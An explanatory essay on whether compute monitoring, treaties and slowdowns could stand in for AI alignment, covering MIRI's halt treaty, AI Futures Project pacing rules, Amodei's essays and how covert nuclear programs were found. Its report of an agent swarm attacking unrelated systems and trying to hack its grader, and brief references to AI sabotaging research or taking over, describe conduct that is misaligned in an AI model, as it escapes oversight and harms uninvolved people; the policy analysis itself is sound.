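# Can monitoring and prohibition substitute for alignment in preventing dangerous AI?

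## What would it mean for monitoring and bans to replace alignment?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Whether anyone can do this in time for very capable AI is an open question. Some people who doubt it propose instead that governments monitor the computing hardware AI depends on and ban the dangerous kinds of development. They reason that nobody would need to control a system that was never built.

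"Monitoring" here means watching developers, chips and data centers, not how an AI model behaves. Monitoring and bans are appealing partly because governments have long experience inspecting factories and counting weapons, but almost none shaping a machine's goals.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It does not exist yet, though several companies have said they want to build it.

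Compute is the computing power that developers use to create or run AI, or the chips that supply it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so it would need about 3,000 years to do that much work. Developers therefore run many thousands of chips in parallel. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing power of one H100, a unit used to compare stocks of different chips.

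Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished model to produce output. The distinction matters to anyone drafting a ban, because a government may want to forbid new training while letting people go on using the models they have. Unfortunately, most chips that can run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods points out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favors a halt.)

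### Why compute is the usual target

AI progress has three technical inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them across a border in seconds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that make chips easier to regulate. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialized chips in power-hungry data centers. Chips are excludable because a government can physically keep them from a buyer. Compute is quantifiable, both in chips and in operations. The supply chain is also concentrated, with very few firms controlling key steps.

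Production of the most advanced AI chips is highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

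A rule built on these properties is usually a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer must report a run or may not carry it out. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, exceeded that limit, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the paper's figure. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. The two limits fit together because 16 such chips, running without pause at 10^15 operations a second each, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

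Regulators care about what a model can do, and training compute is only a proxy for that. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, so a threshold that is safe one year may be too high a few years later.

### Three versions of the claim

People who hope a ban can do the job of alignment may have quite different policies in mind, with different standards of success.

A permanent ban on dangerous AI must never fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban has a 1 percent chance each year of collapsing or missing a successful secret project. The chance of at least one failure is then about 10 percent over ten years, 40 percent over fifty and 63 percent over a hundred. Any constant yearly risk, however small, would eventually make failure nearly certain, so the risk would have to keep shrinking. According to the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, the planning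 scenario *AI 2040* rejects a complete and permanent pause for similar reasons. It expects such a pause to fall apart within years or decades, and the danger from covert projects to grow the longer the pause lasts.

A temporary halt forbids dangerous AI until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty of this type, and they suggest what might justify lifting the halt: an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. They think this could take decades. A small yearly risk of failure is tolerable because the halt is temporary. But the halt has to last until the alignment research is done. If the research made no progress, the world would face the same danger even after twenty years of perfect enforcement.

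A slowdown limits only the pace. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario just mentioned, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the recommendation as a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, although the scenario also contains a full pause, from 2035 to 2040. A slowdown succeeds if the total risk along the slower path is lower than along the fast one, and that does not follow automatically. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out the trade-off in a formula for the danger at any moment:

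hazard = (danger of having a model this capable + danger of the latest step up) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge. Developers who go slowly know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, which shrinks the whole expression. But they also spend more months at each level, and the danger of having the model accumulates every month. In Gan's calibration, a year of ordinary safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36, so delay can greatly reduce the total danger. That calibration is a scenario and not a measurement, and if safety research is much less productive than it assumes, the danger added by the extra months could outweigh the gain.

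Read literally, only a permanent ban would replace alignment, since a halt or a slowdown ends with somebody building the system.

### A two-factor model of the risk

Splitting a large risk into steps and multiplying the probabilities is an established method in this field. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six steps, from the feasibility of powerful AI to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and arrived at about 5 percent by 2070. For comparing bans with alignment, two steps are enough:

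risk ≈ (chance that someone builds dangerous AI) × (chance that the builder cannot control it, if they do)

Monitoring and bans are meant to reduce the chance that someone builds dangerous AI, while alignment is meant to reduce the chance of losing control of it once built. The table shows four cases with invented numbers, which serve only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Case | Chance of building | Chance of losing control, if built | Risk |
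|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Ban, with one hurried secret builder left | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Ban, with a secret builder as careful as today's developers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| No ban, much better alignment | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

By this measure, the ban fails when the secret builder is hurried. Governments have cut the chance of building by a factor of 4.5, surely at great expense, but the risk is unchanged because the chance of losing control has risen by the same factor. With an equally careful secret builder, the same ban removes more than three quarters of the risk.

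The formula also gives "replace" a definite meaning. Suppose a government will accept a 1 percent risk. If alignment contributes nothing, so that anyone who builds the system is certain to lose control of it, enforcement must hold the chance of building to 1 percent. If alignment lowers the chance of losing control to 20 percent, enforcement can let the chance of building rise to 5 percent. To replace alignment, a ban must therefore meet the 1 percent limit.

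The two factors are not independent, and there are several reasons to expect a project that defies a ban to take less care than an average developer today. One is that a ban deters people who take the danger seriously, so those who carry on are disproportionately people who do not.

Secrecy also limits how many people can work on making an AI safe. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that only a few dozen people in a secret project would be responsible for making the AI trustworthy and checking that it was. It estimates that opening the work to outside researchers would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety questions. These numbers are guesses, and the essay is about companies hiding their progress in a world without a ban, but a project hiding from inspectors could hardly invite more reviewers.

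Haste is another factor, though the evidence for it is thinner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing involves giving up some safety for competitive advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a race to the bottom on safety between the United States and China. The reasoning comes from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In the model, each competitor picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A lower level improves its odds of winning, but the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its own safety level. Each competitor's cuts to safety encourage the others to cut as well.

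Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this on 338 people. Each round, players in pairs chose between a Safe move, worth one step, and an Unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and a higher payoff but with a growing chance of a personal setback. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no difference between maximums of 60 and 90 percent. In later, exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after an opponent had done so and when they were behind. The finding about being behind is fragile because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

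None of this work is based on observing someone break a ban. A secret builder whose rivals all obey the ban isn't in a race, so they might work slowly and carefully, unless fear of discovery gave them a new reason to hurry. They could also use published alignment research, which could lower their chance of losing control. So 0.9 may well be too pessimistic, but assuming that the violator will be as careful as everyone else would be too optimistic.

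The two-factor model leaves out deliberate misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that alignment may refer to the intentions of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. An AI system perfectly aligned with its user will help that user build a biological weapon if the user wants one and nothing else prevents it. The same applies to a small group that wants to seize power. Scher and colleagues warn that an aligned superintelligence could give its owners unrivaled economic, military or technological strength.

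Suppose that a builder who keeps control of the system has a 10 percent chance, another invented number, of using it to cause a catastrophe. Without a ban, the total risk rises from 0.18 to about 0.25, and even flawless alignment would leave a risk of 0.09. With the ban and the hurried builder, the total risk hardly changes, at 0.18, because that builder seldom keeps control. Counting misuse therefore strengthens the case for bans, which reduce both dangers by preventing the system from being built.

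### The chain a ban needs

In the table, a single number, 0.2, stood for everything a ban has to accomplish. In practice that number depends on five separate tasks.

1. Find the hardware. Inspectors need to locate the chips that already exist and follow new ones from the factory. That means dealing with undeclared compute (chips that owners have hidden) as well as declared compute (chips that owners have reported).

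2. Verify its use. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish that nobody is using them for forbidden training. This is verification in the narrow sense, and it is awkward because the same chips do both permitted and forbidden work.

3. Cover what hardware does not reveal. If governments control only compute, better algorithms and data will go on raising what a given number of chips can do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concludes that a halt needs chip controls and limits on research together, and that research calls for other tools, such as whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

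4. Respond to cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten stop their analysis at the moment of detection and say openly that they do not specify what should follow. Scher and colleagues propose diplomacy and sanctions first, with escalation to other means of disrupting a project. Whatever the response, it has to come before the violator finishes.

5. Keep all this up for long enough. For a permanent ban that means indefinitely, and for a halt it means until the alignment work is done. The task may get harder with time. In Gan's model the world's stock of compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that breaks out in secret catches up faster, and the others have less time to react.

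If a ban depended on five independent tasks, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and failed if any one of them failed, it would succeed only 59 percent of the time. At 98 percent each, it would succeed 90 percent of the time. This calculation is probably too pessimistic about some of the tasks, because one can make up for another's failure. For example, a whistleblower may expose a data center that satellites missed. Deterrence also helps. A government that sees a 50 percent chance of being discovered may decide not to start a banned project, provided it believes discovery would have bad consequences for it.

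## Who proposes bans or slowdowns, and who thinks they cannot work?

Advocates of restraint disagree about how much to ask for. MIRI's draft treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence until alignment research catches up. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, want development to slow but not stop. Amodei also argues that a halt cannot work, and in January 2026 he thought that no substantial slowdown could work either.

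### MIRI's treaty for a halt

Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft in November 2025. They argue that nobody knows how to align an AI far more capable than people, and that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. They report that many experts see around a 10 percent chance of future AI causing human extinction, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

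They also think waiting for clearer evidence would make a halt harder. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive inspections. Meanwhile, chips keep spreading, so inspectors have more to find.

A halt also has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let others continue, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

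The draft therefore puts those two countries in charge. They would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with influence over AI development. The council would start small so that its members can change the rules quickly. Other governments would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions.

The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

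| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

One H100 at full speed would take about four months to perform 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they expect negotiators to revise the numbers.

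To enforce these limits, the coalition would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. It would also track new chips from the factory. Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. An owner could keep 16 H100-equivalents outside these sites, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

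Scher and colleagues argue against registering only new chips, even though that might be easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They don't trust voluntary registration either, because each of the two powers would assume that the other was hiding chips.

The limits leave a gap in the middle band, where runs require approval. Anyone could keep sixteen H100s without inspection, and at full speed they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. An owner could therefore carry out such a run without asking for approval, and inspectors would have to learn of it some other way. A prohibited run would take the same chips about two years, so the ban on those runs is much harder to evade with so few chips.

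Alongside the limits on compute, the treaty would restrict research that leads toward superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information. They also acknowledge that some governments might misuse the monitoring to control their own citizens. They think the present course carries a greater risk of this kind of abuse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling it.

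They also made the treaty more permissive than it could have been. Existing chips would stay in service so that people could keep using current AI, but a government that decided to break the agreement would then already have the hardware. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories instead, that government might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

The authors believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025. They admit that the political will did not exist, and propose starting gradually with transparency and confidence-building measures. By their reasoning, every year of delay weakens the treaty, because hardware spreads and algorithms improve.

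### The AI Futures Project's slowdown

Plan A, the ten-year slowdown set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026, lets the world's stock of compute grow but tries to suppress progress in algorithms. It also requires developers to make their ideas public.

That last requirement drew the sharpest criticism in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One reader argued that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave their discoveries away, as Google did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The reader wanted penalties for spreading new methods. One of the plan's authors replied that such a rule would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, and was open to the stricter version if it gained enough political support.

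Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The project also describes a much longer pause, called Plan S, which one of its authors wrote "might even be better than Plan A". The proposals for a halt and a slowdown are therefore more alike than their names imply. Supporters of both want more time, and they disagree partly about how much time governments would agree to.

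In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, an international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. The project's later *How to pace the US frontier* considers the opposite order and sets out four rules that the US government could impose on American companies without waiting for China. The numbers in the rules are examples.

| Option | Rule |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to run existing models for customers |
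| Compute shares | At least 70 percent of compute goes to customers and 25 percent to published safety research |
| Older models only | Companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier |
| Risk cap | No company may incur more than a 1 percent existential risk per month |

The pause is the simplest to enforce, but the project regards it as a stopgap and recommends either the compute shares or the nine-month rule as the next step. Auditors can't easily distinguish safety research from work that makes AI more capable, so the compute-share rule requires companies to publish the code and results of any work that uses the compute reserved for safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors.

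The weakness of fixed shares is that most of the delay comes early, when AI is less dangerous. The nine-month rule slows progress more as AI becomes more capable. It also delays the point when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best of the four if governments can carry it out well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how dangerous each company's work was likely to be in the coming months. In the project's example, the cap reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent under full-speed development to about 40 percent, while keeping the United States ahead of China. The essay converts the 40 percent figure into roughly 1 percent a month, assuming three leading companies. This is plausible, because three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every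 month would reach a combined 40 percent in about 17 months.

The essay itself calls this limit enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project tolerates the limit because the example assumes that China does not regulate adequately, and the project would tighten it if China did. MIRI's authors consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and conclude that only a global policy would be adequate. For someone who accepts both groups' numbers, the case for a treaty with China is very strong, because so much of the remaining danger comes from having to stay ahead of China.

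The cap has practical problems too. Assessors would have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, and companies would press them to keep the estimate low. The project also warns that a hostile government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable" for two reasons. First, he wrote that powerful AI is so simple to make that it almost emerges spontaneously from enough data and computation. Second, he argued that authoritarian countries would continue if companies in democracies stopped. He did not see how anyone could persuade those governments to give up a technology with such great economic and military value when there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

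Slow politics adds to the difficulty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the industry to slow down. Two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its performance. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

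He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He argues that current models offer plenty to study, so even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

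ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks the possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei believes countries would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress. He compares this to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

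Both of his reasons for changing his mind concern the need for a slowdown, and neither provides the enforcement mechanism he had found missing in January. His main answer to that problem is to propose a limit that demands little of governments, in the hope that they will accept it more readily. The approach is reasonable, but no government has yet accepted such a limit on AI, so there is no direct evidence that it would work.

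In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that developers can make it safe. If Anthropic ever came to believe that they could not, he writes, it would stop. The essay proposes an American law that combines risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader slowdown in frontier development. Amodei would also keep the controls on chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety.

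### Support, suspicion and resistance

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right" within hours of the September essay. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised access for outside evaluators. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

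More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. This is a more modest request than asking for a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and Amodei signed it.

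In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what exactly prevented four people as powerful as Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing to limit AI, when all of them said it posed a huge and imminent risk. By mid-September all four had publicly backed a slowdown. By early December they still had no binding agreement on how fast to go, so shared support for a slowdown was evidently not enough. ABC News lists global and domestic competition and the profit motive among the remaining obstacles. At the time of the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 while it continued its safety work.

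Some critics saw the proposal as self-interested. According to Berkowitz, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's warning but notes that it did not lead Anthropic to delay its share sale.

Karpf also questions the comparison between the proposed evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties. An evaluator invited by a company has no such power. This is a sound objection to the voluntary first step, but a weaker one to the law that Anthropic also wants, which would allow the government to block unsafe models.

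The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practices Anthropic encourages other companies to copy are "woefully inadequate". But Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

The White House was much less receptive. ABC News lists President Trump's pushback among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown and says his administration does not want to lose the American lead over China. According to Parekh's summary of the first weekend, Washington and Beijing had both declined to join.

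The same government had shown that it could act against companies at home. Parekh writes that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. This is evidence that a government can quickly stop a company from selling a model, but it is little evidence that officials could detect and stop training inside a company, and no evidence that they could stop it in another country.

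### Where things stood in early December 2026

On September 29, about two weeks after the dispute over Amodei's essay, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?*, published by the law firm Arnold & Porter in November 2026, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published by Reuters in December 2026, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

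International efforts are even looser. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

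None of these measures is a verified limit on development, but the auditors may help prepare for one, since any later limit would need people inside the companies who could check it.

### What the camps disagree about

Much of the argument depends on whether China would accept a limit and keep to it. MIRI and Amodei agree that a halt in democratic countries alone would fail. MIRI expects leaders in the United States and China to act once they understand the danger, while Amodei wrote in his January essay that he saw no way to convince authoritarian governments to stop. Neither side has much direct evidence, because the two governments have not yet tried to negotiate a halt.

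The size of the American lead limits how much American companies can slow down on their own. Amodei would like to gain a year or two for alignment research. If the lead is only about six months, as MIRI researchers estimated in 2025, American companies cannot slow down that much and stay ahead unless China slows down too. The AI Futures Project thinks China would slow down to some extent, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. It would help to know how much of China's progress depends on such copying.

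The camps also differ on how long alignment will take. A delay of one or two years could be very valuable if Amodei is right that researchers can learn a lot from current models. MIRI's authors think that even five years might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last decades. That would make the inspectors' job much harder, particularly if better algorithms kept reducing the number of chips a secret project needed.

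It is unclear whether a modest limit would be easier to maintain than a strict one. Governments would probably sign a modest limit more readily, as Amodei expects, but inspectors might find it harder to check. They would have to judge how fast permitted research was going and what part AI played in it, whereas under a complete pause on frontier training they would only have to confirm that none was taking place.

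## How were secret nuclear and biological weapons programs discovered?

Governments have hidden large weapons programs before, so there is some evidence about how long a forbidden project can stay secret and what gives it away. The table shows four well-documented cases.

| Program | Start | Discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | 1982 | 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector, aerial photographs and surprise inspections |
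| South Africa, nuclear | Between 1971 and 1974 | Test site in 1977, finished bombs in 1993 | Satellites, then the government's own announcement |
| Libya, nuclear | Revived in 1995 | 2003, after years of suspicion | Spying on its supplier, then the government's own disclosure |
| Soviet Union, biological | Expanded from 1973 | 1989 | A defector |

Routine inspections exposed none of these programs. In Iraq and Libya, international inspectors checked the declared nuclear sites while the secret work went on elsewhere. South Africa kept them out of its weapons plant, and the treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspectors.

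### What nuclear inspectors check

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, checks that these countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its system of accounting and inspection is called safeguards.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how inspectors verify a government's declared nuclear material. The government reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors visit and check the figures by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. They also compare each building with its floor plan. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.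 If the seals are intact, inspectors don't need to repeat the last count.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on its type. The IAEA chose these intervals so that it would notice a loss before anyone could turn the missing material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, though critics think a bomb could take considerably less.

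Inspectors can't measure every container precisely, so they check many containers quickly to see whether someone has emptied a few, and precisely measure a random sample to see whether someone has taken a little from many. If an operator takes a little material from 50 containers out of 1,000, inspectors who measure 45 at random have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 50, which is roughly the standard the IAEA sets itself for the most sensitive material.

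This works well for material that inspectors know about. Until the 1990s, the IAEA did little to look for anything else.

### Iraq: a secret program on an inspected site

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two of the inspectors who uncovered the program, reports that Iraqi officials later said they decided on it after Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. The work began the next year at Tuwaitha, a research center that the IAEA was already inspecting. Inspectors went there twice a year, but the areas they visited covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992).

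By 1991 Iraq's nuclear program employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and Davis and Kay put its total value at $5 billion to $10 billion. It enriched uranium mainly by electromagnetic separation. Magnets bend a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter atoms needed for a bomb curve more tightly than the heavier ones, so a machine can collect them separately. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it. Intelligence agencies and outside experts considered it unpromising and overlooked the possibility of Iraq using it.

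Iraq's purchases also revealed little. Any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools and electronics without a special license. Iraq ordered the iron cores for its magnets from a European foundry in a rough shape chosen to avoid suspicion, then finished them in Iraq.

The main enrichment plant stood at Tarmiya, 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. It had no air defenses or rows of fences, although the army had closed off the surrounding area. During the Gulf War, American planners thought it might be a missile factory or a different kind of enrichment plant. A plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment from it. When the Americans saw this in reconnaissance pictures, they concluded that the site was important, and bombers destroyed it.

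After the ceasefire, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found wrecked buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. The electricity supply at Tarmiya was far too large for the factory Iraq said the site had been. During the visit, an Iraqi engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic project. Aerial photographs then showed workers digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha, and veterans of the Manhattan Project studied the pictures from Tarmiya.

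On June 28 inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound. Guards refused to let them search it, but some of the team climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove around the compound and photographed the magnets on the trucks while Iraqi security men shot at them. Nine days later Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported. It kept denying that it was designing a bomb until September, when inspectors seized the project's records in Baghdad. Some of the records were in a building across the street from hotels the inspection teams had used for months.

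Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. IAEA reports quoted by the Federation of American Scientists gave late 1992 as the earliest date for a device made with Iraqi uranium. The head of the program said Iraq planned to build several weapons before testing one, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, so a test explosion would not have given an early warning.

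The world found out about Iraq's program in time largely because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Even then, finding it took a defector, spy photographs and search powers that no undefeated government had ever granted.

### The Additional Protocol

Baker lists several explanations that experts have offered for why the inspectors had not looked for secret sites. The people who negotiated the original agreements assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report such sites. They thought that most countries could not build a whole chain of nuclear plants alone, and that governments would never accept more intrusive inspections. They also knew of no good way for the IAEA to search. The IAEA could request a special inspection, but Davis and Kay write that it had never done so, and that no government had asked it to do so in Iraq.

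The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program led to the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that governments can add to their existing inspection agreements. A government that accepts it must report much more, including research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuges (the spinning machines most countries use to enrich uranium), and other buildings on the same site as a nuclear facility. The last requirement would have covered Iraq's work at Tuwaitha.

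Inspectors can also visit places where the government has declared nothing, usually with 24 hours' notice. They wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, because enrichment scatters tiny particles that are very hard to clean up. A government may say it cannot provide access to a place, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

The inspectors still need to know where to go. Baker concludes that they depend mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which share them voluntarily and irregularly. The agencies also need the inspectors, because other governments may distrust a spy agency's accusation but accept a laboratory result from the IAEA.

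Even with the extra powers, establishing that a country is hiding nothing takes a long time. In 2021 the IAEA was still trying to determine this for 60 of the 132 countries that had both agreements in force. The protocol is also voluntary, and many countries have not accepted it.

### South Africa: discovered early, but not stopped

South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Until it joined, the IAEA could inspect a research reactor and a power station there, but not the pilot plant that enriched uranium for weapons. The case therefore shows how well foreign spying worked, but provides little evidence about safeguards.

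Sources disagree about when South Africa's nuclear explosives program began. Stumpf (1995), who led the committee that dismantled it, dates the first approved work to 1971 and says the aim then was to use nuclear explosives for construction. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes an American intelligence report that dates the start of a weapons program to 1973.

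In August 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union learned, probably from satellites, that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. They applied intense diplomatic pressure, and the South African government abandoned the site that month but continued its weapons program. It completed its first device containing enriched uranium in November 1979 and five more during the 1980s.

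Stumpf estimates that South Africa's whole nuclear weapons program cost about $200 million, one twenty-fifth of the lower estimate for Iraq's. South Africa wanted only a few simple bombs and developed its own method of enrichment. Monitors who expected every nuclear program to be as large as Iraq's would have looked for the wrong signs.

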